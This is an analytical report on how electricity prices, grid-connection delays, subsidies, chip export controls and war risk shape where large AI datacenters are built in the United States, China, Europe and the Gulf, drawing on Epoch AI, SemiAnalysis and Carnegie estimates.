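An AI cluster earns much more than it spends on electricity. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimated that a company renting out AI computing takes in $10–12 billion a year per GW. That is $0.8–1 billion a month, more than a year of electricity costs in Epoch AI's model. If power costs $50/MWh more at one site, the cluster spends an extra $355 million a year there, which is less than two weeks of revenue.

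This comparison exaggerates the value of speed, because most of the revenue pays for the cluster. Epoch AI puts annual costs at $8.5 billion, including a normal return for investors. That leaves $1.5–3.5 billion a year, or $125–290 million a month. The extra $355 million a year would take between a tenth and a quarter of the annual remainder.

A late opening may only postpone revenue if the chips arrive when the site is ready, since the owner pays for them later and can still use them for their full life. A delay is much worse if the chips are already there, because the owner earns nothing while bearing nearly all of the $7.9 billion in annual costs other than electricity, about $660 million a month.

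Nishball and colleagues allow for some of this. They estimate that opening 200 MW six months early has a net present value (the gain in today's money after costs) of $400–500 million. Pandey and colleagues had cited $1–1.2 billion in revenue for the same head start. For a full gigawatt, the net present value comes to $330–420 million for each month gained, which equals the cost of seven to eight months of electricity in Epoch AI's model.

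*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), compares how delay and electricity price affect the value of a 100 MW datacenter. Its model covers 12 years, plus the datacenter's remaining value at the end. In the United States the datacenter is worth about $10 billion, and the report calculates how much each setback would reduce that value.

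| Change to a 100 MW US datacenter | Value lost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Opens 3 months late | 178 |
| Opens 6 months late | 353 |
| Opens 1 year late | 543 |
| Electricity costs 50% more | 221 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |

They assume that grid power costs $75/MWh, so an extra $50/MWh for the life of the site would cost roughly $290 million, about the same as a five-month delay. The $87/MWh gap between average US and EU prices would cost about $510 million, slightly less than a one-year delay. Paying more for power to open sooner is still worthwhile if it avoids a long enough delay, but two weeks of revenue is a poor guide to how long that delay must be.

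Their result depends on high revenue. At full capacity, the modeled datacenter initially takes in nearly $200 million a month, or almost $24 billion a year per GW, about twice the SemiAnalysis estimate. They calculate that 5% more revenue would make the site 8.5% more valuable. If the relationship holds in the other direction, halving revenue would remove about 85% of the site's value. Delaying such a marginal project would cost little, but its power bill would not shrink, so the electricity price could matter more than the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that power costs matter more when datacenters are less profitable.

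The United Arab Emirates ranks first of ten countries in their model, 3.5% ahead of the United States before any effects of the 2026 war. Speed also seems to be the main reason here, because they expect projects in the Emirates to open sooner. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, left out differences in connection times and found similar total costs in the two countries, with cheaper energy in the United States.

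*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* supports the same conclusion for sites within the United States. The 2026 study compares a grid connection, onsite gas, and solar panels with batteries, holding reliability equal. In that comparison, the value of running the chips sooner outweighs the differences in energy cost.

### How far to trust the revenue figures

SemiAnalysis sells forecasts and consulting on chips and datacenters, so it has a commercial interest in the boom it describes. Even so, its estimates of revenue from ordinary rentals have been fairly steady. In June 2026, Nishball and colleagues estimated $12–13 billion a year per GW. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, used $12 billion, based on a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour that they considered conservative, and estimated that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion.

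Such figures also depend on whether a gigawatt means IT power or total facility power. At Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.4, revenue of $12 billion per GW of IT power is $8.6 billion per GW of facility power.

Some buyers pay much more for computing power they can get quickly. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos expect SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, to charge $30–50 billion a year per GW for large clusters available within three to five months. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) reported in *Meta Compute* that SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google bring in three and four times as much per megawatt as its competitors charge.

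Payments per GPU support the same conclusion and don't depend on how a gigawatt is defined. According to *The Warring States Period Frontier Labs Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for 220,000 GPUs, and Google's parent company pays $920 million a month for 110,000. That is about $7.80 and $11.50 per GPU-hour, or 2.6 and 3.8 times the usual $3. If a cluster earns $50 billion a year per GW, one month's revenue would pay for seven years of electricity. But either side can cancel these deals within 90 days, so they are weak evidence of what a cluster will earn over its lifetime.

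The August study uses a simulation to estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn over $100 billion a year per GW by selling access to their models. That revenue also has to pay for developing the models, but the estimate helps explain why an AI developer might accept almost any electricity price to get more computing.

A shortage of chips would make an early opening less valuable. Nishball and colleagues think that chip manufacturing capacity now limits the industry more than power does, and that there will be more datacenter space than chips to fill it for the next few years. Opening a site early gains a company little if it can't get more chips, unless it has chips that would otherwise sit idle.

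Electricity would also matter more if chips became cheaper. In Nishball and colleagues' breakdown, halving the cost of IT equipment raises electricity's share of total cost from 7.6% to about 12%. If competition then pushed rental prices down, a site with expensive power could lose money on business that was still profitable elsewhere.

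## Where the large clusters are being built, and with what power and subsidies

In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing capacity was in the United States and about 15% was in China. The European Union had less than 5% that year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Companies chose most of these locations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the research paper that reported the US and Chinese figures, found that industry's share of total AI computing grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

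Newer data on individual sites shows the same concentration. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had documented 99 AI datacenters with 15.7 GW of IT power. The five largest are all in the United States and have 28% of that capacity: SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 MW), Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana (1,037 MW), OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta (636 MW). Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each.

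The data is skewed toward the United States. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that the data covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. But Epoch AI includes smaller sites outside the United States than inside it, so it has probably not missed an operating gigawatt cluster in Europe or the Gulf.

Announced capacity is much more evenly spread than operating capacity. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, except for Oxagon, whose figures come from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Announcements in the last column don't always specify IT power.

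| Site | Operating | Next stage | Announced total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in early 2027 | |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | | |
| Stargate Shackelford County, Texas | 0 (April 2026) | First building due late 2026 | 1,400 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 351 MW in early 2028 | |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 0 (November 2026) | 200 MW, estimated for December 2026 | 5,000 MW |
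| Humain Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | 0 (September 2026) | 100 MW | 1,500 MW |

### United States: gas turbines and tax exemptions

American developers can find cheap electricity more easily than they can get connected to it. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues wrote that datacenter developers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts of new connections every month, while just over one gigawatt had been approved in the previous year. Many connection requests were speculative. In mid-2024, the utility AEP Ohio had 35 gigawatts of requests, and 68% came from developers who didn't control the land. Speculative requests lengthen the queue for everyone else. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a connection can reach seven years.

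Most of the large clusters that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush for power. The locations of operating sites therefore partly reflect where the grid had spare capacity at that time.

The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, used gas generators to power its first Memphis cluster before grid power arrived. According to Cleanview, which tracks datacenter power projects, xAI switched on the cluster in September 2024, four months after the first truck-mounted generators arrived. It had a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs at one point showed 35.

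For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and ran power lines to Memphis. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to Mississippi granting permits sooner than Tennessee would have. The company rented many of the turbines to avoid waiting for new ones, and SemiAnalysis found that xAI accounted for two-thirds of the order book of Solaris, a rental firm. Work on the land began in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first 239 MW of IT power to October 2025 and 946 MW to June 2026.

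In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle placed what was then the largest order for onsite gas generation, a 2.3 GW plant for the Shackelford County campus. The plant's capacity is 64% greater than the campus's IT power because it also has to run the cooling on hot days and make up for engines that fail. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the project's seven US sites, lists onsite generation as the only power source for three of them, which make up 5.4 GW of the roughly 9.6 GW planned. Epoch AI expects onsite generation to save time but raise costs.

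These turbine purchases are unusually direct evidence that buyers will pay more to get power sooner. A company that builds in Texas instead of Germany gets cheaper electricity, quicker permits and easier access to chips all at once, so it is unclear which of these drove the choice. A company already building in Texas could wait for grid power at around $60/MWh, but those that install turbines generate their own at a cost that IEA analysts put at $180–220/MWh. The premium of $120–160/MWh is about as large as the whole gap between Texan and German industrial electricity prices in 2025.

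Some buyers pay less than that. The IEA estimate assumes enough spare turbines for very reliable power, but training runs can tolerate interruptions, so xAI in Memphis and the developer Crusoe in Abilene could install fewer spares. They also avoided buying diesel backup generators. Both planned to use gas as a temporary supply until they could connect to the grid, so they expected to pay the premium for only a year or two. A company willing to pay a German price for electricity in Texas for that long may not accept the same price in Germany for twelve years.

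State governments subsidize datacenters mainly through tax breaks. Many exempt servers from sales tax, and because servers are expensive, this is worth more than almost any discount on electricity. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per GW of IT power. At 6.25%, the state rate in Texas, the tax would be about $1.6 billion, or 2.7 years of electricity bills in Epoch AI's cost model. Spread over the life of the equipment with interest, the exemption saves $390 million a year, equivalent to cutting the electricity price by $55/MWh.

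The Carnegie model supports a figure of this size. Using it, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing typical state tax incentives would cost a 100 MW datacenter $338 million over its life, about as much as a $57/MWh increase in its electricity price. The federal rule that lets companies deduct equipment costs immediately is worth only $61 million.

A sales tax exemption on servers can easily outweigh the difference in power prices between two states. It does less to explain why clusters are in the United States rather than Europe, since European businesses can usually reclaim the value-added tax on their servers.

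### China: plenty of power, too few chips

China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that the country has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

The Chinese government has tried to move computing closer to power supplies. Since 2022, its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme has steered datacenters from the crowded coast to inland provinces such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou. Huawei's Horinger site, near the Inner Mongolian capital, is in one of the programme's hubs. Construction began in October 2023, and the first building opened 20 months later with 42 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. By comparison, Colossus 2 had 239 MW after eight months. Horinger has since reached 170 MW, but its computing capacity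 is 7% of Colossus 2's, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Some of the western capacity is idle. About 76% of the racks in the Horinger area are in use. In 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. The two figures may measure different things, because racks can be in use but do little computing. Empty racks also don't prove a lack of demand, since some may be waiting for chips.

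Local governments in China also subsidize electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had offered to cut datacenters' power bills by up to half, but only if they used Chinese chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 1.9 times as much power as Nvidia's equivalent for the same memory bandwidth, so halving the bill would roughly cancel the extra electricity cost. The subsidy seems designed to make Chinese chips affordable to run.

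Export controls are the main reason for the shortage of chips. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese factories can't make up the difference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate China's output of AI chips in 2026 at 1–2% of American companies' output. Smuggling fills part of the gap. Research listed under Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 Nvidia H100 equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a national total of about 2 million H100 equivalents, compared with almost 1.5 million now at Colossus 2 alone.

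*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites two other estimates of the American lead: fivefold in total computing, from Epoch AI, and up to tenfold in high-performance clusters, from the research organization RAND.

Looser chip export controls would test how much electricity matters. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and could let it build some of the world's largest AI datacenters. CFR wants the controls to stay, so it has reason to stress what China would gain. But if gigawatt clusters appeared in Inner Mongolia soon after the chips arrived, with electricity prices unchanged, a lack of chips would be the obvious explanation for their absence today.

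### Europe: long waits and large promises

Europe's major publicly reported AI datacenters together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site. High electricity prices may be one reason, but developers in Europe also wait longer for grid connections. Ember found in 2025 that a connection took seven to ten years on average in the traditional hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin.

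Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from a project's approval to its first operation, averaging sites that wait for the grid with sites that start on gas turbines. Their estimate is 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. They think American timelines would be closer to Germany's if developers couldn't use onsite gas. Their figures assume a favorable location in each country, such as Texas in the United States, and actual projects vary widely.

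The EU's own effort has been slow. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories", large computing clusters that it plans to support. A year later, no construction had begun. By comparison, OpenAI's site in Abilene received its first chips in June 2025 and was running more than 200 MW of computing equipment by December.

Private plans have grown since March 2024, when Patel and colleagues wrote that nobody was planning gigawatt clusters in Europe. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, has pledged up to €75 billion for 5 GW of datacenters in France, or about $17 billion per GW at the 2025 exchange rate. Epoch AI estimates the full cost at $38 billion per GW of IT power, of which $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. SoftBank's money would therefore pay for the buildings but only a small part of the chips, and others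 would have to fund the rest. Unlike Germany, France has a list of sites that the government has already prepared for large datacenters.

The Nordic countries offer electricity as cheap as America's and a climate that reduces cooling costs. In the Carnegie model, Finland would overtake the United States if American projects took a year longer. So far the Nordic projects have been smaller. The best known is near Narvik in northern Norway. OpenAI and its partners announced it in July 2025 and planned to start with 230 MW of hydroelectric power.

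Germany subsidizes electricity for energy-intensive firms, while Britain is offering a discount specifically for datacenters. In November 2025, the British government promised to cut electricity prices by up to £24/MWh (about $32) in Scottish "AI Growth Zones" from 2027, and by less in the north of England. For a gigawatt cluster, the Scottish discount would be worth about $225 million a year. Grid connections also take around three years in Scotland, compared with five or more in the rest of Britain.

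### The Gulf: state backing, American chips and war

In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1 GW datacenter, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI.

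The main public support is priority on the grid. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a datacenter in the UAE would open in 22 months, two months sooner than in the United States, leaving aside any delays from the 2026 war. But Zanon (2026) pointed out in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the whole campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of current national demand.

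Chips may limit the campus before power does. The United States decides how many the Emirates can import, however cheap their electricity is. In return for access, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American datacenters. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the reported allowance is 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 came with 239 MW of IT power, so a year's allowance would use a little over 200 MW. At that rate, filling a gigawatt would take more than four years, though newer chips draw more power each and would fill it sooner.

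Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, plans more than 6 GW, but its deals so far are much smaller. In October 2026 it agreed to an 84 MW expansion with Nvidia, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In November, the state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Of this, $293 million is for chips that need about 25 MW, and $373 million is for grid connections that could one day serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The state is paying to have power ready before there are chips, or perhaps customers, to use it. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that finding those customers could be hard.

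In March 2026, after war broke out, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon datacenters in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

Some observers think the strikes have undone the Gulf's main selling point to investors, its reputation for unusual stability. In CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Joseph Farsakh argues that investors will now hesitate to commit to ten-year projects within range of Iranian drones. Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East.

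Others point out that the projects are going ahead. Farsakh acknowledges that the asset manager Brookfield has confirmed a $20 billion datacenter partnership with Qatar. In September, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that work on the Abu Dhabi campus had continued through the war, with extra protection for workers, and that Humain considered its plans on schedule.

The plans have nevertheless changed. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cited unnamed sources who expected the first gigawatt to proceed with added protection and the rest of the campus to become a network of datacenters across the country, some of them underground. G42 did not deny the report, saying that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review. Scattered sites would be harder to destroy but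 less suitable for the largest training runs, which need their chips close together.

No part of Stargate UAE was operating in late November 2026. Epoch AI estimated that 200 MW would open in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028, but its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war. A similar datacenter elsewhere in the Emirates is more than a year late.

War risk could also cancel the Gulf's price advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider annual insurance premiums of 0.5% of construction and equipment costs after a short war and 1% in a prolonged one. For a $38 billion site, that is $190–380 million a year, or $27–54 for each MWh the cluster uses. At Gulf industrial tariffs, the higher premium would add roughly as much as the operator pays for electricity. With delays and higher building costs included, a prolonged war would drop the Emirates from first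 to sixth of the ten countries in their model.

### Similar prices, very different clusters

Industrial electricity costs roughly the same in Texas, Inner Mongolia, Abu Dhabi and parts of the Nordic region. Price therefore can't explain why Abilene, in Texas, has almost five times as much IT power as Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, or why Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, had none in operation in November. Access to chips, speed and the buyers' home countries are more likely explanations, especially since five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

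Price can still matter where the other conditions are met. Companies have the same access to chips and capital throughout the United States, and Texas has more of the sites in Epoch AI's data than any other state. California, where industrial electricity costs about three times as much, is not among the top five. But Texas is also one of the fastest states to build in, and California is one of the slower ones, so companies could be choosing Texas for speed, cheaper electricity, or both.

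Neither the site data nor the Carnegie model separates these motives. Epoch AI counts a planned datacenter only once construction has begun, so its data leave out every site that developers rejected. The Carnegie model uses assumptions about cost and delay rather than data on companies' actual choices. A statistical study would have to compare chosen sites with rejected ones, using the electricity price and connection date that each utility offered. Developers seldom publish their rejected sites, and many American utilities keep the prices they offer secret.
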